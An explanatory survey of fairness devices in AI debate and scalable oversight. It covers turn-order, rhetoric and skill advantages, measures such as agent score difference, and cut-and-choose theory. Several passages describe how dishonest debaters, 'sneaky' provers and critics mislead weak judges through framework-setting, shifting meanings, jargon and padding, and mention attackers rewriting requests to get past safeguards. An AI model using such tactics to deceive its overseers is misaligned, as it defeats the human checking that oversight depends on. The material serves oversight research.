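# Cut-and-choose, the pie rule and side-swapping in AI debate and other adversarial oversight

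## What are these devices, and which AI contests have sides to swap?

Adversarial oversight is a family of methods for checking the work of AI systems by setting those systems against each other. Usually, two models argue and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides which one won. Suppose two copies of one model disagree about the answer to a question and speak in turn. The copy that speaks last can attack everything its opponent has said, and its own closing argument goes unanswered. If the judge sides with the last speaker more often than not, whichever answer it defends, the verdicts partly reflect speaking order, and training a model on them rewards it for speaking last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found this kind of bias towards the second speaker in debates on questions of opinion (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*),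 but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect of turn order in their debates (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*).

Many contests outside AI favor one side. The first mover has an edge in many board games, whoever cuts a cake could keep the bigger piece, and a football team gains from playing at home. The old, simple remedies are to let one person cut and the other choose, let the second player take over the first player's opening, flip a coin, or play twice with the positions exchanged. Whether these remedies work in an AI contest depends on what the two sides can exchange and on the contest's purpose. A football league is meant to find the better team, while an overseer wants the correct answer to win, whoever defends it.

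### The 2018 debate proposal

Pitting models against each other is meant to help a judge who cannot check the work alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance on others without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. For a third group, the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one, because the flaw is too subtle or the result too large. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Such tasks have since become common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points to models that write software autonomously and do new mathematical research, whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge directly. Researchers use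 the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that are better at the task than their supervisor.

Asking the model to explain its answer is of limited help because a judge who cannot spot the flaw in the answer may also miss it in the explanation. A second model of equal ability can spot the flaw. OpenAI compares the two models to expert witnesses before a jury, whose members lack the expertise but may still see which expert has the better argument.

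In the 2018 proposal, two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount, and neither gains by covering for the other. The model trains by self-play, much as Go programs do. Copies of it play both parts repeatedly, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards whatever wins. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

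Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so the human never surveys all the arguments about beaches, weather and prices. If both agents choose their replies well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

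The paper makes this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. It replaces the human with a procedure H that can check only simple things about a question q. A judge working alone computes H(q). If one model proposes an answer x, the question becomes whether some x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins only if she has a statement that passes whatever the reply. Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With perfect play and enough turns, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

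For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until the disputed range contains only one number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime to decide who wins.

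All of this assumes perfect play and a judge who gets the small final question right. For real debates, the proposal depends on what the paper calls an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the hope is that training will settle at an equilibrium (where neither player gains by changing its strategy) in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper also lists ways this could fail. For example, a human may cling to a false belief that an agent panders to, or lose track of a long exchange.

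Irving and colleagues worry that a debate may be unfair if Alice is much stronger than Bob, because she may get away with lies that he cannot refute. Self-play addresses this by using the same model for both debaters, but one still speaks first and the other second. The paper suggests three remedies for that difference. The agents could make their statements simultaneously, or they could debate the question twice in opposite orders while the human judges the pair of debates. The judge could also give one position a handicap, like *komi*, the bonus points that the second player receives in Go.

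### What a debate has to exchange

A debate has more things to swap than any other format. The easiest to swap is the display order, the order in which the judge reads the finished arguments, but this works only in some debates. In what Kenton and colleagues call simultaneous debate, each debater sees the earlier rounds but not the opponent's current statement, so an experimenter can show either statement first. In sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's statement and answers it, so, as Carro and colleagues observe, reversing the finished texts would put a rebuttal before the statement it rebuts. The experimenter has to change the speaking order and run the debate again.

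The answers can be swapped too, if someone assigns them. In the 2018 proposal, each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, which leaves nothing to swap. Most experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, open debate, in which one debater (the protagonist) gets the answer it prefers and its opponent (the antagonist) gets whatever remains.

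### Other contests between AI systems

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and a judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate. They designed it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model learns to sound truthful because the raters cannot tell whether it is. It is also close to how people use AI every day. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Because the expert has no opponent, consultancy is not strictly a contest between models, and there are no roles to swap or rival arguments to reorder. An experimenter can swap only the answer being argued for, by running the session once for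 each answer.

In the generator-and-critic format, one player produces a solution and the other attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), uses a version in which Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share r of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model learns both roles, so its copies can trade places, but little else can be swapped. Bob has no rival answer to defend, and he can only respond after Alice has given her solution. The format also lacks the even split of a debate between one right and one wrong answer. If Alice's solution is correct, Bob earns a reward only by misleading the judge, and how often he is in that position depends on how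 good Alice is at mathematics. One prompt in the experiments told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he still earned more when the judge rejected them.

Prover-verifier games come from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. The verifier does the judge's job, but it is also a player and learns during the game. Swapping the prover and verifier would defeat the purpose, because the trusted party has to do the checking. The prover's assignment, however, can be swapped. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tell one prover model, with equal probability, to be "helpful" and write a correct solution or to be "sneaky" and write a wrong one that passes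 for correct. The verifier scores each solution separately, so neither role can gain an advantage by having the last word.

Red and blue teams come from security exercises. In *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a definition published by the US standards agency NIST, a red team imitates an attacker, a blue team defends, and a neutral white team referees. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a zero-sum game in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites a request to get past safeguards, and as defender, it responds. Separate models that rate safety decide the outcome. Some requests are harmless but worded to look dangerous, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The model can change roles, but the attack always comes first,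 and there is no pair of rival answers to swap.

### The four devices

In cut-and-choose, one party divides and the other takes the part it prefers. When two children share a slice of cake this way, the child who cuts expects to get the piece the other leaves, and so cuts as evenly as possible. The International Seabed Authority applies the same method to mining exploration (ISA, 2024). A developed state that applies to explore for metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor must divide its area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and the Authority then reserves one part for itself and for developing countries. The device is attractive for oversight because no outsider has to value what is being divided. The two parties have that knowledge, and their own interests lead them to reveal it, at least when both know what the pieces are worth.

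The pie rule applies the same idea to a game. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges, moving first is a large advantage. Under the pie rule, the second player may either let the first move stand or switch places and take it over. Because the opponent can take over a strong opening, the first player looks for a move that leaves the game close to even. More generally, one player makes the opening move or sets the terms, and the other then decides which role to play.

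Random side assignment requires less of the players, who don't need to know which side is easier. School debating teams, for example, flip a coin to decide who argues for the motion. The flip gives both teams the same chance of getting the harder side, but it doesn't make the sides equal, so one team may well end up at a disadvantage.

Side-swapping removes that piece of luck by adding a second contest with the sides exchanged. In many cup competitions, football clubs meet twice, once at each ground, and add up the goals. In AI oversight, side-swapping can mean rerunning a whole debate with the answers or the speaking order exchanged, or just showing the judge the same finished arguments in the other display order, which takes much less work.

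### Truth, role and skill

A debater can win for three reasons. A *truth advantage* is the extra chance of winning that comes from having the correct answer. A *role advantage* comes from having the better position, such as the last word or the critic's part, whatever the truth. A *skill advantage* comes from being more capable or persuasive than the other participant. A debater can persuade without any insight into the question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) built persuasive techniques into its test debates, including padding an argument with extra words and adding jargon.

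In an invented example, two equally skilled debaters would otherwise each win half the time, but having the correct answer adds 15 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, and speaking last adds 20. A debater who has the wrong answer but speaks last wins 50 − 15 + 20 = 55% of the time, so the judge is wrong more often than right. The correct side wins 45% of the time when it speaks first and 85% when it speaks last. If a coin flip decides the order, the correct side wins 65% of the time on average, because the advantage of speaking last cancels out and the 15-point advantage of being correct remains.

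A fairness device in oversight should remove role advantage entirely. It should also remove skill advantage to the extent that skill helps a stronger debater convince the judge of a false answer. Skill at exposing real errors is welcome, and when it works, it increases the truth advantage. The device has to preserve the truth advantage, because nothing else makes the verdicts informative. If a handicap like *komi* were adjusted until correct and incorrect answers each won half their debates, every debater would have an even chance whichever answer it drew, but the verdicts would be no better than coin flips at showing which answer was correct.

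*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* separates the advantage of arguing for the truth from the advantage of being a stronger debater. It treats each debater as two players, one that defends correct answers and one that defends incorrect answers, and gives each a separate Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. The gap between a model's two ratings estimates its truth advantage, and differences in overall rating between models reflect skill.

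Role advantage is worth measuring even where a coin flip would cancel it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical analysis of a simplified debate game, acknowledges that randomising the order or making moves simultaneous easily removes the unfairness to the debaters. But in that model, if the last speaker has such a large advantage that reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is also probably a poor guide to the truth. An overseer who randomises the order without measuring the difference will miss this problem.

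## Which advantages come from the role a model is given and not from the truth?

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the attempts and how they failed in *Writeup*. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a question, another defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked, and a judge who did not know the subject chose between them. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. The first debates, in free text, did not work reliably even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

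### Setting the framework

Some dishonest players dodged questions by pretending not to understand them or by answering with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which points were still open. A subtler tactic was to control the framework by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown.

As an invented example, a dishonest player might argue that the water level must fall when the ice cube melts, because ice shrinks as it melts and the air in the bubble escapes. In fact the level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs the same as the ice did. The honest player has no false premise to attack, and has to persuade the judge to think about weight instead of volume.

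Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go worse when the honest player could only attack the dishonest case than when the honest player built a case. The player who sets the framework for the debate has an advantage, honest or not, and the first speaker is well placed to set it. The team also worried about first-mover and last-mover advantages more generally. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related concern from competitive policy debating, where attack and defence are known to be unequal. The team responded with rules that had both players move at the same time, make a positive case and attack the other's case. Because the team was looking for failures to fix, it did not measure how many debates the framework had decided or how many the new rules corrected.

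In the revised format, each player makes an argument of two to four short claims and then objects to the other's. A player can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is about one challenged objection, and the process repeats until the judge faces a small, specific disagreement. The team let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue, so that any format that worked would have worked under unfavourable conditions.

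Narrowing the dispute exposed another trick. Suppose a dishonest player claims that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The player lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first count, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Either answer is defensible on its own because "between" can be read to include 5, but together they count 5 twice.

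The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the disputed text and quote the answer to the judge. The copies cannot communicate with one another. If a copy answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, only 7 remains and the second count is false. If two copies give different answers, the debater shows the judge the contradiction. An experimenter can produce such a copy of a language model by restarting it from an earlier point in the transcript, but the team had to approximate this with human players, for example by using teams of two.

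Both players have the same right to cross-examine, but cross-examination mainly hurts the one whose case depends on shifting meanings. In the complexity analogy, it extends what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions could take exponentially long to check. It still leaves one large gap, because a dishonest player can build an argument so big that neither player can find the flaw in it, and under these rules an argument that nobody can fault counts as correct.

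### The last word

When debaters speak simultaneously, each must wait a round to answer the other. Sequential debate avoids this wait but gives one side the last word.

Older language models favoured the side that spoke last. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick the winners of debates from the website debate.org. They balanced the sample so that the side that spoke last had won the audience's vote in half of the debates. GPT-3.5 still picked that side about 64% of the time when the prompt labelled the debaters A and B. It also had a separate preference for whichever debater the prompt listed second. Human visitors to the site may have leaned towards the last speaker too, since the side opposing the motion, which usually spoke last, won 55% to 63% of debates, depending on the number of rounds.

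Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models and included simultaneous debates for comparison. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The four models debated one another on these questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

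In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question, and Haiku read the arguments in both display orders. In the sequential debates, the model that spoke first chose its side and the other took the remaining one. The pair then debated again, with the other model choosing its side and speaking first. Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates. If speaking order had no effect on the judge, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and between 128 and 162 roughly 95% of the time. In five pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. In the sixth, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won more than half the debates, but not by a convincing margin. o3 won 76% of the debates in that pairing, and such a wide gap in skill may leave few close contests for speaking order to decide.

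This result is harder to interpret because of how the models chose sides. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge that the experimenters had written to clash with that model's beliefs. In one example, a model that valued duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often dropped their own view and took the side this judge seemed to favour, which they rarely did without a description. But the real judge, Haiku, had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. The second speaker was therefore often left with the side that the first speaker had originally found more convincing.

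The rerun prevents bias from the assignment of sides, as Carro and colleagues argue, because each model opens once, but only when the two models choose opposite sides. When both choose the same side, the second speaker defends the side neither chose in both runs, and its wins could come from that side being better. Haiku's verdicts depended heavily on the question, and on average it picked the same answer in 86% of the 12 sequential debates on a given question. The last word probably helped, but these counts cannot show by how much. Kenton and colleagues found no significant turn-order effect on questions with known answers, which is another reason not to assume that every judge favors the last speaker.

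In the same experiment, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it. If a model's beliefs are mostly true, this gap favours the truth. But Haiku may simply have shared many of those beliefs, and where a model's belief is false, the gap helps the wrong answer. When GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though they were less persuasive overall.

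### Why speaking first wins in a cooperative discussion

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found the opposite bias in another setting also called debate. Teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answered multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, could change their minds at any time, and settled the answer by majority vote. The researchers tested ten combinations of models, each with the strong model speaking first and again with it speaking last.

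Influence was measured on the questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when working alone and the team gave one of their two answers. On these questions, the team gave the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

In these teams the participants are also the judges. An early answer can persuade the models that speak next, and each model it persuades adds a vote. A strong model that speaks last often faces two others that have already settled on an answer, so some of its disadvantage may come from being outnumbered. In an adversarial debate, the opponent will not switch sides. Carro and colleagues, for example, forbade debaters to concede. An early argument there gives the opponent something to attack, and the only vote belongs to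 an outside judge, who hears the second speaker's reply last. Someone designing an oversight contest therefore needs to know who decides the outcome before guessing whether it is better to speak first or last.

Xu and colleagues recovered part of the lost influence without changing the speaking order by instructing the strong model to be less agreeable. This raised its influence by 9.6 points when it spoke last, and accuracy by 1.6 points.

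### Rhetoric

A debater's style can also give it an advantage, regardless of speaking order. Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured this advantage in 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, two models accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each model gave an account of the events, then an argument, then a rebuttal, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The 369 human participants each read one debate without seeing the story and named a culprit.

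In four of the debates, neither side used a special tactic. In each of the other 64, one side used one of four tactics: building its case around facts from its own opening (anchoring), reasoning fallaciously, using professional-sounding jargon, or padding its argument with extra words. The experimenters assigned the tactic to the side accusing the real culprit in half of these debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half, which separates the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

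On average, the tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra words, and none was statistically significant. Only about 75 people judged each tactic, too few to tell which ones work.

Two features of the design probably inflate the average. The experimenters kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so participants never saw weak examples. They also rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent had no chance to point out the fallacy or complain about the jargon, even though the case for debate depends on that kind of reply.

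In the same study, participants were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Let *t* be the percentage points a debater gains from being right, and *r* the points it gains from speaking first. Then 50 + *t* + *r* = 63 and 50 + *t* − *r* = 41, which gives *t* = 2 and *r* = 11. By this estimate, going first was worth more than five times as much as being right, and the rhetorical tactics were worth about four times as much.

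The first speaker's 11-point advantage should be read with caution. Each story had a fixed speaking order, and with only four stories, the first speaker may just have been given the guiltier-looking suspect more often. To make the task hard, the researchers also chose as the innocent suspect the one whom earlier readers of the story had most often blamed. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a judge will always favour the last speaker.

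Spotting the manipulation did not help people find the culprit. When asked afterwards, about 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified which side had used a tactic. They had agreed with that side less often than other participants (48% against 63%), but they named the culprit correctly about as often (52% against 51%). The tactics appeared equally often on the right and the wrong side, so discounting the side that used them led people away from the right answer as often as towards it.

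### Skill

The skill advantage can be large. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, o3 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 61% of debates, GPT-4o in 69% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80%. Every model argued both sides and the judge read both display orders, so neither the choice of side nor the order can explain those margins. The questions were matters of opinion, so o3 did not win by having the correct answer. Irving and colleagues feared a gap like this on factual questions.

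The strong models in Xu and colleagues' teams knew more than the weak ones, and giving them more say usually improved the result, but only up to a point. When the experimenters made the strong model stubborn and the weak models compliant, the strong model had more influence than when it alone had special instructions (71.4% against 68.4%), but accuracy was lower (67.2% against 68.1%). The extra deference suppressed something useful that the weak models had been contributing.

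In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, which removed most of the difference in skill. They avoided sequential debate because of their earlier result, and they swapped the display order. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, and the researchers aimed for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, where judges heard only one side, their accuracy did not improve.

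So a truth advantage can remain when the debaters are evenly matched and neither speaks last. The advantage was modest, about eight points better than a coin flip, and AI judges did not reliably show it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### Measuring the advantage worth keeping

Judge accuracy, the obvious measure of a contest, can be high even when the contest does no checking. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which a model argues for whichever answer it chooses and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate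 on them, even though the method would do nothing to stop the model from lying.

They propose to measure what a model gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the contest twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Write p⊤ for the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p⊥ for the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

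ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, and they do here because this judge tends to believe whichever model is talking. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both models with probability 1, so lying works as well as honesty and the score is log(1) − log(1) = 0.

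In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, both runs produce the same transcript, with the true answer on one side and the false answer on the other, so the two probabilities must add to 1. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 gives the false one 0.2, and the score rises to log(0.8) − log(0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Speaking order can distort the score. In the earlier invented example, being right added 15 points to a debater's chance of winning and speaking last added 20. If we treat those chances as the judge's probabilities, a model that always speaks last gets 0.85 when arguing for the truth and 0.55 when arguing for a falsehood, for a score of 0.44. A model that always speaks first gets 0.45 and 0.15, for a score of 1.10. The gap between truth and falsehood is 30 points in both positions, but the scores differ, so an experimenter who tests only one position could badly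 misjudge the contest. Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives 0.65 and 0.35, for a score of 0.62.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and calculators for some of the debaters. They replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors, which cannot become infinite and has a maximum of 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the judge's existing beliefs scored 1.24, so debate added a little to the judge's own knowledge. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, which suggests that questioning a lone advocate made this judge easier to mislead.

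More persuasive models had higher agent score differences in debate, though not in consultancy. This gives some reason to hope that skill will help honest debaters more than dishonest ones, but the trend is based on five model configurations. In every case, the models also lied because they were asked to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it.

Sequential and simultaneous debate scored about the same, at 1.39 and 1.38 with two turns and 1.37 and 1.42 with four. This is consistent with the evidence for a last-word advantage, because the score measures the gap between true and false answers, which could stay the same even if a judge strongly favoured the last speaker. Detecting that bias requires counting wins separately by speaking position.

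## What do cut-and-choose and the pie rule guarantee, and when do they fail?

Cut-and-choose lets each party secure a fair share on its own, without trusting the other or agreeing on what the pieces are worth. Unlike counting wins by position, it doesn't require many contests or an outsider to keep the tally.

### At least half, by one's own valuation

Suppose each party values the whole cake at 1, and values any two separate pieces together at the sum of their individual values. The cutter can guarantee itself 1/2 by cutting the cake into two pieces that it values equally. The chooser's values for the two pieces add up to 1, so at least one piece is worth 1/2 or more to the chooser, who can take it. Neither party then prefers the other's piece, a property called envy-freeness in fair-division theory.

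Each party is guaranteed only half by its own valuation, and how much more it gets depends on what the cutter knows about the chooser's preferences. Suppose the cutter values a cake by its length, while the chooser cares only about the chocolate, which is spread evenly over the first 40%. A cutter who doesn't know this cuts the cake in the middle to guarantee itself half. The chooser takes the left piece, which holds all the chocolate, and the cutter gets 50% of the cake. A cutter who does know can cut just past the 20% mark instead. The left piece then holds slightly more than half of the chocolate, so the chooser still takes it, and the cutter keeps almost 80% of the cake.

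Both cuts satisfy the guarantee, but the chooser benefits from the parties' different tastes in one case and the cutter does in the other, depending on who knows what. Ignorance is also wasteful here, because a cut at 0.4 would have given the chooser all the chocolate and the cutter 0.6, which is better for the cutter than the safe cut and no worse for the chooser. However, a selfish cutter who knew enough to cut at 0.4 would move the cut further, towards 0.2.

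The chooser also has to be able to see what is in the pieces, or the choice gives no protection. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents*, point to an early case in Hesiod's *Theogony*, nearly 2,800 years old, in which Prometheus divides a sacrificial ox and Zeus chooses. In Hesiod's story, Prometheus hides the good meat inside the ox's stomach and covers the bones with fat.

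### When the cutter has to guess

Most cutters know something about the chooser's tastes, but not everything. *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) studies this case. The cutter sorts several goods into two piles and may split a good between the piles. Each party knows its own values but has only a probability distribution for the other's.

A cutter who knew the chooser's values could easily find its best division. It would rank the goods by how much more it values them than the chooser does, then add goods to the chooser's pile, starting from the bottom of the ranking, until the chooser just preferred that pile. Usually only one good would need splitting.

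A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's preferences must gamble or hedge. In one of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, the first good is worth 4 to both parties. The second is worth 16 to the cutter and either 1 or 12 to the chooser, with equal probability. If the cutter puts the goods in separate piles, a chooser who values the second good at 1 takes the first and leaves the cutter 16, while a chooser who values it at 12 takes it and leaves the cutter 4. The cutter gets 10 on average, half of its total of 20. The cutter does better by putting two thirds of the second good in one pile and everything else in the other. A chooser who values the second good at 1 then prefers the other pile, and one who values it at 12 is indifferent. The cutter is certain to get 10.67, provided that the indifferent chooser breaks the tie in the cutter's favour.

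Knowing the chooser's type would help the cutter much more. Against a chooser who values the second good at 1, the cutter could keep all of that good and three eighths of the first, for a total of 17.5. Against the other type, the most the cutter can get is still 10.67. An informed cutter would therefore average about 14.1, and a cutter who doesn't know the type gets roughly a quarter less.

The chooser is still guaranteed at least half of the total value, by its own valuation. The cutter gets at least half only on average, since it could always choose an even split. If it gambles on an uneven split and loses, it can end up with less.

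Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser also ask which role is better before either party knows its values. If each party's value for each good is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the guarantee of half is worth 0.25 per good on average. With two goods, the cutter expects 0.264 per good and the chooser 0.381. The cutter puts most of its favourite good in one pile, and the rest of that good in the second pile with all of the other good. If the chooser prefers the other good, it gets all of it.

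With a very large number of goods, the advantage shifts to the cutter, who gets 0.375 per good while the chooser gets 0.25. The cutter still knows nothing about the chooser's taste in any single good, but the total value of a large pile is predictable. With 100 goods, the cutter on average puts its 45 favourites in one pile and the other 55 in the second. Both piles are random assortments to the chooser, who takes the smaller one only 4% of the time. As the number of goods grows, the cutter can get close to keeping its favourite half, which has an average value of 0.75 per good, or 0.375 when averaged across the whole set.

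The number of goods at which the advantage switches depends on how widely values vary. When Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser drew the values from a bell curve around 1, the switch came at about 15 goods. More variation favours the cutter, who can set aside the goods it likes best and give up a larger number that it hardly wants. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser quote the economists Nicolò and Yu, who write that neither party envies the other's share, yet "the chooser envies the role of the divider". Whether the chooser would rather be the cutter depends on how well the cutter can predict the choice.

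### When the same two parties meet again

A cutter who cannot predict the chooser at first can learn to do so over repeated rounds. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues analyse a game in which an identical cake arrives every day and the same party always cuts (*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, 2024). If the chooser takes its preferred piece every time, each choice shows the cutter which side of the cut contains the chooser's midpoint, where the chooser would value both pieces equally. The cutter can find that midpoint by binary search, halving the possible range with each cut.

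In the chocolate example, the midpoint is 0.2. The cutter begins at 0.5, and the chooser takes the left piece, which shows that the midpoint is further left. The cutter tries 0.25, and the chooser takes the left piece again. At 0.125 the left piece has less than half the chocolate, so the chooser takes the right piece and the cutter gets only 0.125. A cut at 0.1875 also leaves the cutter with the smaller piece, but one at about 0.219 gives it 0.78. After five days the cutter has averaged only 0.47, less than the safe cut would have given it. But it can now repeat the last cut indefinitely, and by day ten its average is 0.625. The chooser, who got all the chocolate on the first day, now gets about 55% of it every day.

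Brânzei and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total amount by which the cutter falls short of what it would have earned by knowing the chooser's midpoint from the start. Against a chooser who always takes the better piece, regret over T days is at most of order log T. In other words, doubling the number of days adds only about a constant amount to the total cost, and the cost per day shrinks towards zero. (The theorem assumes that every part of the cake has some value to both parties, so a chooser in the example would need at least a slight liking for plain cake.)

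A chooser can't stop this just by occasionally taking the worse piece to mislead the cutter. Suppose the chooser's total sacrifice from such tricks over T rounds grows no faster than T^α, for some α below 1. A cutter who knows α can keep its regret, meaning its total shortfall from what full knowledge would have given it, to order T^((α+1)/2) log T, and some such choosers can force it to lose almost that much. A cutter who does not know α can still keep regret to order T/log T. Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the cutter's average shortfall per round approaches zero in the long run.

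The chooser can protect itself if it is willing to give up more. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a chooser who sees each cut has a strategy that, over T days, holds the cutter's average to at most 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/√T, whatever the cutter does. The chooser's own average is at least 1/2 − 1/√T, which is 0.49 over 10,000 days. The cutter has a similar strategy that secures it nearly half and holds the chooser's average to at most 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/ln T, which shrinks much more slowly.

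The chooser's defence guarantees that the cutter will not get much more than half of the cake. It does not guarantee the chooser any more cake, because taking the better piece every day already gives the chooser at least 1/2. A chooser who only wants cake therefore has little reason to use the defence, but one who is competing with the cutter has a reason to.

Another repair is to make the chooser call "left" or "right" before seeing the cut. The chooser must then be unpredictable, because a cutter who knew the call would be "right" could cut at the far right edge and leave nothing there. The chooser can randomise so that both parties average 1/2 in expectation. Brânzei and colleagues also show that if both parties simply respond each day to the other's past behaviour, their averages approach 1/2 at a rate of 1/√T.

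### Partners who split up

Business partners who fall out cannot divide a company in two, but one can buy out the other. Many American partnership agreements provide for a "Texas shootout", in which one partner, the cutter, names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. If the company is worth x to the cutter, naming a price of x/2 guarantees a payoff of x/2, because the cutter either sells for x/2 or pays x/2 for something worth x.

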